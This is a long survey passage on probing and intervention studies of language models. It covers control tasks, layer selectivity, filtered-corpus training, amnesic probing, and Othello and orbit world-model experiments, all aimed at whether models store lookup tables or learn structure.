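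The researchers selected 9,966 English words and ten models, five encoders and five next-token models of up to 32 billion parameters. For each feature and layer, they drew 4,000 words at random and split them into five parts. They trained a linear regression on four parts and predicted people's ratings for the fifth, using each part once as the test set. They repeated this procedure with ten random draws. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's ratings that the predictions explain. On new words, it can fall below zero if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

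Their control task shuffles the ratings among the words. Every test word is new to the probe, so memorising shuffled ratings can't help, and the control scores lay between −0.58 and −0.01. Selectivity is the probe's score minus its control score, so a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.50 and a control score of −0.10 has a selectivity of 0.60. These values are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity values.

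Common words tend to be familiar and learned early in life, so a probe for age of acquisition might in fact be detecting word frequency. Shuffling the ages also can't rule this out, because it breaks their connection with frequency too, and the control score falls whichever of the two the probe was using. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully separate such overlapping features.

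Selectivity was not highest in the final layer for any combination of feature and model. In the next-token models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network in fewer than 1% of cases. This counts against the common practice of using final-layer vectors to represent meaning, but it fits the theory of prediction. In a next-token model, the final vector at "dog" has to specify what might come after "dog", and it need not keep the properties of dogs in an easily readable form. A lower score in the final layer doesn't mean that the information is gone.

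In encoders, 7.4% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network when measured by selectivity, but 29.7% were when measured by plain $R^2$. The results also depended on how Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained the vectors. They ran each word through the model in three ways: alone, in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word …?", and in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the resulting vectors. Adding context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and improved the result for every feature. Words alone gave sharper and later peaks, while words in context kept 80 to 90% of their peak selectivity through large parts of the network. A researcher who tried only isolated words might have reported that meaning is concentrated in a few layers.

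The relative order of the features was more robust. Frequency and similar properties tended to peak early, while pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning peaked later. With averaged contexts, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. This extends the order found in BERT to much larger models, though some of the ten had further training after pretraining and so did not learn from prediction alone.

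### How the objective shapes the vectors

To find out what an objective contributes, researchers have to vary it and keep other things fixed. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma et al., 2025) used five-word sentences to test whether a probe could predict a property of one word, such as whether the sentence's object is alive, from the vector of another. With BERT, accuracy was high whichever word the vector came from, because masked prediction lets each position draw on the words on both sides of it. Llama reads from left to right, and its probes performed very poorly when the vector came from a word before the one whose property was being predicted.

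Feng and colleagues then examined versions of Llama that other researchers had trained further to predict masked tokens from the words on both sides. The vectors in these versions held more information about later words but less about earlier ones. Additional contrastive training helped preserve both kinds of information.

A common complaint about MLM is that it ties representations to surface words, since the correct answer is always one exact token. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, tested this with two small encoders that had the same architecture and were trained on the same Wikipedia text. One learned from MLM alone. The other also had to predict the representation of hidden stretches of text, as in a JEPA, and minimised

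$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}},$$

where training adjusts $\lambda$ along with the other parameters.

The hybrid and the MLM model scored similarly on linear probes for sentence-level tasks. On the sentiment of film reviews, the hybrid scored 67.6% and the MLM model 68.7%. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they scored 50.8% and 51.4%. A separate probe was used to predict the most frequent token in a sentence from a single vector for the sentence. The hybrid did worse on this probe on all five datasets, with 0.663 against 0.754 on the film reviews. The hybrid seems to keep less information about word identity while doing almost as well on the sentence-level tasks, as one would expect from the complaint about MLM.

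The size of this effect depends on the method of combining word vectors into a sentence vector. The figures above use attention pooling, a weighted average. With a plain average, the scores on the film reviews were about 0.755 and 0.770. With the largest value in each dimension, the hybrid scored slightly higher on one dataset, at 0.587 against 0.578.

The hybrid may have kept less word identity partly because its loss function put less pressure on it to predict words. The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$. The JEPA loss, one minus a cosine similarity, can't exceed 2, while the MLM loss starts at around 10. As long as the MLM loss is larger, training raises $\lambda$ and so reduces the weight on MLM. A comparison with $\lambda$ fixed at several values would help to separate this explanation from the others.

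Both models were also weak. They made only three passes through a modest collection of text, and both were close to chance at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Boukhari ran no control task, so the token probe's own capacity remains unmeasured. Together with the layer results, the experiment supports a moderate version of the complaint. MLM does reward keeping word identity, but the lexeme is much harder to read in the final layer of BERT-base, which learned mainly from MLM, while inflection remains easy to read.

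### Information and ease of reading

The most general objection to probing is that it may be measuring the wrong thing. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Pimentel and colleagues put the matter in terms of information theory in 2020. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the representation that a frozen model computes from it, and $Y$ a linguistic property. With $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another,

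$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;S).$$

A representation computed from a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself. If different sentences always receive different representations, it contains exactly as much. BERT's vectors then contain as much information about parts of speech as the raw text, and so do those of an untrained network that keeps every sentence distinct. On this view, researchers should estimate the information with the most accurate probe available, however complex. They will nearly always find that the information is present, but they can't learn anything about pretraining from that result.

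Pretraining can still change how easily a simple probe can recover the information. The structural probe recovered 59.8% of links from the untrained network and 77.0% from ELMo, although both started from the same word vectors. Such a comparison is meaningful only if the probe is limited and is the same for both networks.

How easily a probe can read a word's properties from a language model helps test whether the model is a lookup table. If the model stored an arbitrary code for each word, a probe could memorise the codes and their tags, but it would do no better with real tags than with random ones, and it could not predict anything about a word it was not trained on. The selectivity for inflection and the predictions for new words in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study are evidence against such codes. They don't rule out that the model has also memorised many passages, because the probes test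 how the model represents words, not whether it can reproduce its training text.

A probe's high accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that probes could detect certain part-of-speech distinctions at every layer of BERT with over 80% accuracy, but removing those distinctions affected BERT's word predictions far more at some layers than at others.

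## Experiments that alter the training text or the internal states

To find out what a model uses to make predictions, researchers have to change something and see whether the predictions change. They can edit the training text and train a new model on it, or edit the activations of a trained model while it processes a sentence.

### Removing a construction from the training text

Patil and colleagues introduced filtered-corpus training in 2024. They chose a grammatical construction, removed the sentences that contained it, trained a new model on the rest, and tested that model on the missing construction. One filter removed every sentence whose subject had a prepositional phrase attached, as in "the dogs near the gate bark". *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes the study, reports that filtering did little harm to the models' grammaticality judgements.

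If a model handles a construction that never occurred in training, it must have worked it out from other sentences, because a table of stored answers would have no entry for it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) takes two terms for this from research on how children learn language. Direct evidence is an example of the construction itself, and indirect evidence is anything else from which a learner can infer it. The experiment follows the same logic as deleting month pairs from a co-occurrence matrix, except that here the researchers edited real text and trained again.

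The most detailed case concerns phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained next-token models on 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person might encounter growing up. They found 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of the utterances, and trained some models without them.

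Each test item was a new phrase of this type. A model passed only if it preferred the phrase to all four corrupted versions, which for this example would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without any such phrases passed 47%. Even 47% is well above chance, since a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the right one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give a lower chance rate of 6.25% because they treat the four comparisons as independent coin tosses, even though all four involve the same phrase.

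The comparison with n-gram models is relevant to the storage claim because an n-gram model is close to a lookup table. It predicts each word from stored counts of short word sequences. N-gram models using two-word and four-word sequences scored 0%, although their training text still contained the construction.

Misra and Mahowald estimated that the search had missed at most 300 examples. To test whether so few could matter, they replaced 300 genuine examples with phrases in an ungrammatical order. The models' scores on both orders hardly changed. The filtered models also matched people's preferences among adjectives, scoring "a blue five pencils" lower than phrases with adjectives such as "mere" or "beautiful".

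To find the source of this knowledge, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions. Models trained without sentences that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days is all we need", assigned unseen examples a 36.5% lower likelihood on average. Removing phrases that look more similar, such as "the usual forty dollars fine", had almost no effect. Part of the knowledge came from shallower word frequencies. In the training text, "a" or "an" was about 14.6 times as likely to precede an adjective as a number, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Evening out those frequencies also hurt the models' performance, more than removing an equal amount of random text did.

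Direct examples still helped, as the gap between 47% and 70% shows. Models also generally learned the construction better from 1,224 examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from the same number of examples with fewer different words.

### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might be related. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched without such guesses for indirect evidence about the 15 grammatical phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied. They trained five small next-token models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored each sentence by its influence on the models' grammatical preferences.

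The preferences come from minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that is low when the model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability. If $q$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, $g_i$ the gradient of the ordinary training loss on sentence $i$, $N$ the number of sentences and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, then removing sentence $i$ should change $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly

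$$\frac{1}{N}\,q^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

A large positive value means that learning to predict the sentence also teaches the grammatical preference. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical, so Dai and colleagues approximated it. They also rescaled the scores to stop sentences with large gradients from dominating.

For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct evidence, took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the text), and retrained the models without them. Accuracy on new minimal pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, and the median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing one phenomenon's sentences mainly affected that phenomenon, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on any other.

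One test pair was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and an ungrammatical version ending in "itself". One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and "themselves" but no relative clause between them. The influential sentences generally shared few extra words with the test pairs, but they matched parts of the construction's grammatical description at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

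Some of this generalisation is modest. For three of the 15 phenomena, the filters remove a construction only when it contains words from the test. "Those products" therefore counts as indirect evidence that "this" can't precede "sketches", because "products" is not on the list of test words. Nobody checked a sample of the influential sentences by hand for examples the filters had missed. The losses tended to be largest where the models were weakest. One exception was the rule that allows "ever" after "only". The models scored 82% on it, but removing its indirect evidence lowered the score by 42 points more than removing random text did, so a good score can depend on a small set of sentences.

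Dai and colleagues also cite studies that found weak generalisation from indirect evidence, including *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, and others in which it failed for particular constructions. The filtering experiments therefore show that, in the cases where the model succeeded, it didn't rely on a table of stored constructions, but they don't show that a language model can infer every rule of grammar from any text.

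### Training on shuffled sentences

An older experiment seems to point the other way. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within every sentence of a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, so that no word stayed in its place. They then trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to predict hidden words in the scrambled text. English expresses much of its syntax through word order, so if MLM's success depends on syntax, the shuffling should have made the model much worse.

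After fine-tuning on normally ordered examples, the model trained on shuffled sentences was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than the one trained on normal text. A third model was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removed the links between words in a sentence as well as their order. It did 18 points worse than the normal model. Knowing which words occur together is therefore enough for most of the benefit on these benchmarks. Sinha and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence largely explains the success of MLM, rather than the discovery of grammar.

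The table gives the three models' scores in percent. In the two fine-tuned tasks, the models judged whether a sentence answers a question and whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning. The grammar probe has a hidden layer and predicts which word each word depends on. The verb test used no further training. The model chose between a singular and a plural verb in a sentence with a distracting noun, where guessing gives 50%.

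| Training text | Question answering | Paraphrases | Grammar probe | Choice of verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 92.5 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled within sentences | 89.1 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Random words | 66.9 | 58.6 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

The verb column is a reason not to interpret the other columns too strongly. Shuffling lowered the model's score by 32 points on a test of its own word choices. On a second test of this kind, which used pairs of artificial sentences, the score fell from 88.1% to 70.7%, although on a third it hardly fell. The grammar probe scored 80.1% on a model that had never seen a sentence. That score must come largely from the probe and from information about individual words, the problem that control tasks were designed to expose.

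When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks, so the models were learning about word order from the labelled examples. A benchmark score after fine-tuning therefore reflects both what a model learned from MLM and what it learned from labels.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled text kept some of its order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right sequence. A model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also regained some of their original word pairs by chance. A linear probe on the model trained on shuffled text correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of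 the time, compared with 80% for the model trained on normal text and 50% for one with no information about position.

They also tested the models on harder tasks. To work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who explained the theory, and the words don't show that without their order. On a collection of such problems, the normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Across the tasks that depend most on context, the average gap was 8.1 points.

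*Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) recounts that several groups had found shuffling words made little difference to scores on standard benchmarks, then examines the pretraining task itself. Those earlier results are best read as a warning that a high benchmark score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has learned syntax, because word co-occurrence can produce most of that score. A model's own choice of verb, however, depends heavily on having seen words in order during training.

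### Deleting a property from the activations

Retraining shows what a model needs from its text, but not which of its internal representations it uses. *Amnesic Probing* tests this by deleting information about a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors. It first trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors. It then replaces each vector $h$ with its projection $Ph$ onto the directions the classifier ignores, so that $WPh = 0$, where $W$ contains the classifier's weights. It trains another classifier on the projected vectors, removes the directions that one uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

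BERT then predicts the hidden word from the edited vector. Because any deletion might reduce accuracy, a control removes the same number of random directions. BERT normally predicted 57.0% of hidden words correctly. Its accuracy fell to 33.3% when information about broad parts of speech was removed, compared with 54.6% after random deletion. The drop was largest for function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

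A model may also make little use of a property that a probe can read from its internal states. A probe could tell with 85.5% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet deleting that information from the final layer lowered word-prediction accuracy by less than one point. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion hurt the prediction of words left visible in the input.

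However, INLP can remove far more than the property it targets. To delete grammatical relations, such as subject and object, it identified 820 directions in vectors with only 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.7%, but random deletion on the same scale also reduced it to 4.7%, so the result provides no evidence about grammar.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with more precise tools. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average vector of words without the label to the average vector of words with it. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the labels. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy on hidden words after the deletion, with its accuracy after an equal number of random deletions in brackets.

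| Deleted property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relations | 17.0% (9.2%) | 44.6% (56.7%) | 48.2% (56.5%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 13.9% (4.7%) | 34.2% (56.7%) | 37.6% (56.6%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 33.3% (54.3%) | 48.6% (56.9%) | 50.4% (56.7%) |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. The newer methods removed 12 to 45 directions instead of hundreds, and targeted deletion did clearly more damage than random deletion every time. The figures come from single runs, but the gaps are large. BERT uses parts of speech and grammatical relations to predict words, although the damage from losing broad parts of speech is about 7 or 8 points, well below the INLP estimate of 24.

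### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Deleting a property doesn't show whether the model uses it correctly. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed the value of a property and predicted the mistake that should follow. In "The skater the officers love … happy", the missing verb should be "is", because its subject is "skater". Changing BERT's internal states to represent that verb as part of the relative clause "the officers love" should make BERT more likely to predict "are".

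They used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to contain information about number. Let $h^N$ be the part of a vector at right angles to all eight directions $w$, each of length 1. The edited vectors are

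$$h^{\text{in}} = h^N + \alpha\sum_w |w^\top h|\,w, \qquad h^{\text{out}} = h^N - \alpha\sum_w |w^\top h|\,w,$$

where $\alpha$, set to 4, controls the strength. Every classifier now places the word firmly inside the clause or firmly outside it, and the rest of the vector stays the same.

BERT originally gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8%, counting only "is" and "are". Moving the verb inside the clause raised this by up to 14 points, with the largest effect in layer 7 of 12. Moving it outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the wrong verb's probability by up to 16 points. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause, and edits along random directions did not produce this pattern.

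Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly. For example, directions learned from clauses like "that the employee welcomed" also worked on clauses like "that was welcomed by the employee". BERT therefore has a partly general representation of relative clauses, as well as representations of particular types. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb in the predicted way.

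### Judging an edit by a probe or by the output

Li and Subramani extended this kind of work to recent models by steering inflection. They averaged the vectors for words in one form, such as the past tense, and for words in another, such as the "-ing" form. They added the difference $v$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the vector of a word like "jumped". At moderate strengths the edit usually succeeded in most of the models. Steering worked less well in the middle layers of models that compress their representations into few dimensions there, even though probes could still detect the inflection.

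But Li and Subramani counted an edit as successful if their own linear classifier changed its answer from "-ed" to "-ing". They did not check whether the model's next words changed. If $w_{\text{ing}}$ and $w_{\text{ed}}$ are the classifier's weights for the two forms, the edit raises the score of "-ing" relative to "-ed" by

$$\lambda\,(w_{\text{ing}}-w_{\text{ed}})^\top v,$$

which is the same amount for every word. As long as this number is positive, a strong enough edit will always change the classifier's answer, whether or not the model uses the direction. The experiment supports the claim that inflection lies along a few directions. It is not evidence that the model uses those directions to choose words, which the experiments on BERT tested directly.

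Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used both kinds of test. They edited BERT's representation of whether the subject was singular or plural in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". They then used separate probes to score, from 0 to 1, how completely the edit changed the represented number of the subject and how well it preserved that of the other noun. In the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preservation. The method that Ravfogel and colleagues had used on relative clauses scored 1.00 and 0.72.

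BERT's output was consistent with the probe results. Before the changes, BERT chose the right verb in 98.6% of sentences. Replacing singular with plural, or the reverse, made it choose the wrong one almost every time in most settings. Deletion had a weaker and less consistent effect. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion creates an unnatural state, since a vector for "boy" can become a vector for "boys", but no English noun corresponds to a vector without grammatical number. This unnatural state could account for part of a drop in accuracy after deletion.

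No method did well on both measures in every layer. Linear edits were the most reliable in BERT's last three layers, but edits based on non-linear probes worked better in the first nine. Linear deletion can therefore miss information that the model stores non-linearly. Later layers may also restore what an edit removed. When *Amnesic Probing* deleted information about broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, for words left visible in the input, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

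For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues treat a predicted change in the output as evidence that a model uses a property, but are more cautious when the output doesn't change. Exact predictions are hard to make for natural language, because many words can fit a gap. Editing the board state represented inside a model trained on game moves allows a stricter test, because the rules determine which moves should become legal.

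## Experiments in artificial worlds with known rules

Experimenters write the rules of an artificial world and know its true state at every step, so they can check whether a model has recovered them. With real video, they can only test whether a model expects physically plausible events. But even a model that predicts perfectly may not have learned the true rules, because different rules can produce the same data.

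Suppose X is a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y copies X with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. The two matching pairs then have probability 0.45 each, and the two mismatched pairs 0.05 each. If Y is the fair coin instead, and X copies it with probability 0.9, all four probabilities stay the same. For a masked model that predicts one variable from the other, the lowest possible loss is 0.325 in both worlds, and the same predictions achieve it. More data of this kind can't help the model determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

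Time order helps if the data include it. When X always happens before Y, Y can't cause X, but a hidden variable could still cause both. If X and Y each copy a hidden coin with probability 0.947, they again agree 90% of the time.

Recorded interventions are more informative. Suppose an experimenter sets Y by a separate coin toss in some examples and marks those examples in the data. If X causes Y, then Y no longer helps predict X in these examples, and the best prediction for X is 0.5 whatever the value of Y. A model that kept predicting a match with probability 0.9 would have a loss of 1.204 on them instead of 0.693. If Y causes X, predicting a match with probability 0.9 is still correct.

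Varied environments can also help. In a second environment, X might be 1 in 80% of cases while Y copies it as before. The probability that Y matches X is still 0.9 for both values of X, but the probability that X is 1 when Y is 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.973. Only the rule from X to Y holds in both environments, which suggests that X is the cause, provided the change of environment affected nothing else.

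Only the grammar experiment below uses masked prediction; the Othello, lattice and orbit models predict the next token. Both objectives leave causal direction open in the coin example, and both reward a model for representing whatever changes its predictions. But a masked model also sees what comes after the gap. If one move were masked in an Othello game that filled the board, the model could pick the only square missing from the list, without knowing anything about the position. The next-token results therefore show what prediction can teach a network, but masking might not teach the same thing.

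### Parsing in masked models

A probabilistic context-free grammar generates sentences by applying rules with fixed probabilities. One rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase" and "verb phrase", and another might replace "noun" with "dog". Each choice depends only on the symbol it replaces, so "gate" is as likely as "dog" to be the subject of "barks" if the two nouns are equally common. Probes for syntax therefore can't succeed by detecting which meanings go together.

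Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, took such a grammar from newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed. They proved that the Inside-Outside algorithm, a standard method for parsing with these grammars, gives the lowest possible masked-prediction loss on text that the grammar generates. To see why, let $\beta_i(A)$ be the probability that the grammar produces all the visible words with category $A$ in the gap at position $i$. The algorithm computes this "outside" probability by adding up every parse tree that fits. The probability of a hidden word $w$ is then

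$$p(w\mid \text{visible words}) \;\propto\; \sum_A \beta_i(A)\,\Pr[A\to w].$$

A perfect predictor has to arrive at the same probabilities, either by weighing the possible trees or by some equivalent calculation.

A network like BERT may not have room for this. For a 25-word sentence, the exact construction for the English grammar needs about 1,600 attention heads per layer and 80,000 dimensions, while BERT-base has 12 heads and 768 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues found that an approximate version could work with 15 heads by tracking only the most common categories and compressing their probabilities. It had a parsing score (F1) of 71.3 on real sentences, compared with 78.8 for the exact algorithm. It would still need about 50 layers, more than BERT-base has, so the construction shows that much of the computation can be compressed, but not that BERT performs it.

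They then trained several RoBERTa models on text from the grammar and probed them for the tree. With the 12-layer model, a linear probe scored 71.3 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 73.7. The exact algorithm, with full knowledge of the grammar, scored 81.6, and probes on the input vectors scored below 41. When they trained the probes on artificial text and tested them on newspaper sentences, the scores were 64.3 and 67.0.

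Linear and non-linear probes also predicted the probability that a stretch of words forms a phrase, which the Inside-Outside algorithm computes as an intermediate step. The non-linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values for stretches of two words and 0.77 for stretches of ten. For the linear probe, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.51.

The control task supports the tree results. At the input layer, a linear probe learned random word labels better than real tree depths, with 75.8% accuracy against 60.6%. At layer 9, it scored 59.5% on the random labels and 80.1% on the real depths. So pretraining made the tree structure easier to read. The match with the algorithm's quantities is weaker evidence about how the network works, because the researchers didn't edit those quantities to see whether the predicted words changed.

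### The Othello board

Board games allow that kind of edit. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on who owns each disc, which a list of moves doesn't state directly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received each game as a sequence of moves, with each move represented by one of 60 tokens, one per playable square. It received no information about the board's layout, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

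To test for memorisation, they trained another model on data with no games that opened on the square C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the test games was 0.02%. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so the model may have seen some of the test positions before, but it couldn't have memorised the missing sequences.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes never had an error rate below 20%. Non-linear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network and about 26% on an untrained one.

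*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model stores the board in a simpler form than it had seemed. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) in place of "black" and "white". With these labels the rules are the same for both players, so the model can use one procedure on every turn. To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is. No weighted sum of the two gives the answer, as with "red square or blue circle" in the earlier example of shapes and colours.

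Both groups tested whether the model uses its representation of the board by changing one square of it in the model's activations. They worked out from the rules which moves should then be legal and compared these with the model's top predictions. The score counts illegal moves included in those predictions and legal moves left out.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
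| Change a square, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Swap a disc's owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe decoded the new board. Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer. The result for unreachable positions is the strongest evidence against a lookup table, because no legal game, including those in training, could have led to them.

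The model may also use a shortcut in the second half of the game. From about move 30, the correct list of legal moves was sometimes readable in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. A shortcut is plausible because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. The model still uses the board, since edits to late positions left an average of only 0.11 errors.

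In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven language models, including T5 and BART, all learned the board's layout. They trained all seven to predict the next move, so this extends the earlier finding to other networks but not to masked prediction.

### The inductive bias probe

A model may represent the state of its world and still not rely on it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by examining *inductive bias*, the way a learner tends to generalise when a few examples leave several answers open. A model that has organised its knowledge around the true state should generalise according to that state.

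Their simplest world is a lattice of five positions in a row. A walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it one step left, one step right or nowhere. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so any task that depends only on position should have the same answer for both. The inductive bias probe has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 100 examples with these labels.
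3. Record its predictions for sequences outside those examples.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the true state. The probe gives two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right].$$

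R-IB is high if the model treats sequences with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats sequences with different states differently. A model that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Model | Lattice: R-IB, D-IB | Othello: R-IB, D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.84 |
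| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.44, 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.56, 0.61 |

After pretraining, every model's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. But the transformer's lattice scores were mediocre, and pretraining made it worse at telling Othello positions apart. The LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from one token to the next, did much better than the transformer on the lattice.

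The next token gives a model no reason to distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4 of the lattice, because all three moves are legal at each. Different Othello boards can also permit the same moves. The transformer's D-IB in Othello was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Models fine-tuned to draw the whole board also made mistakes, but the boards they drew often had the correct set of legal moves, which is enough to predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues connect this with a separate analysis of an Othello model, which found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game.

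These scores are compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT. The edits show that the model uses an internal representation of the board to choose moves, while the probe measures whether it generalises by board after a little fine-tuning. Random labels are also a very hard test for Othello, because a model that represents the board square by square will naturally give similar boards similar answers, but even nearly identical boards get unrelated random labels.

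Pretraining did help with more natural tasks. When the task was to say whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate and the untrained one 75.4%. Models with better inductive bias scores also tended to do better on such tasks.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues applied the idea to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated the bins as tokens and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

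Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by describing them as ellipses. Newton explained them by a force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two bodies' masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The same law applies to many problems besides orbits. To see which kind of knowledge the transformer had, Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned it on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

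They then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. On orbits from our own solar system, it saw 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 systems, predicted forces in others and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise the predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

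which doesn't depend on distance at all.

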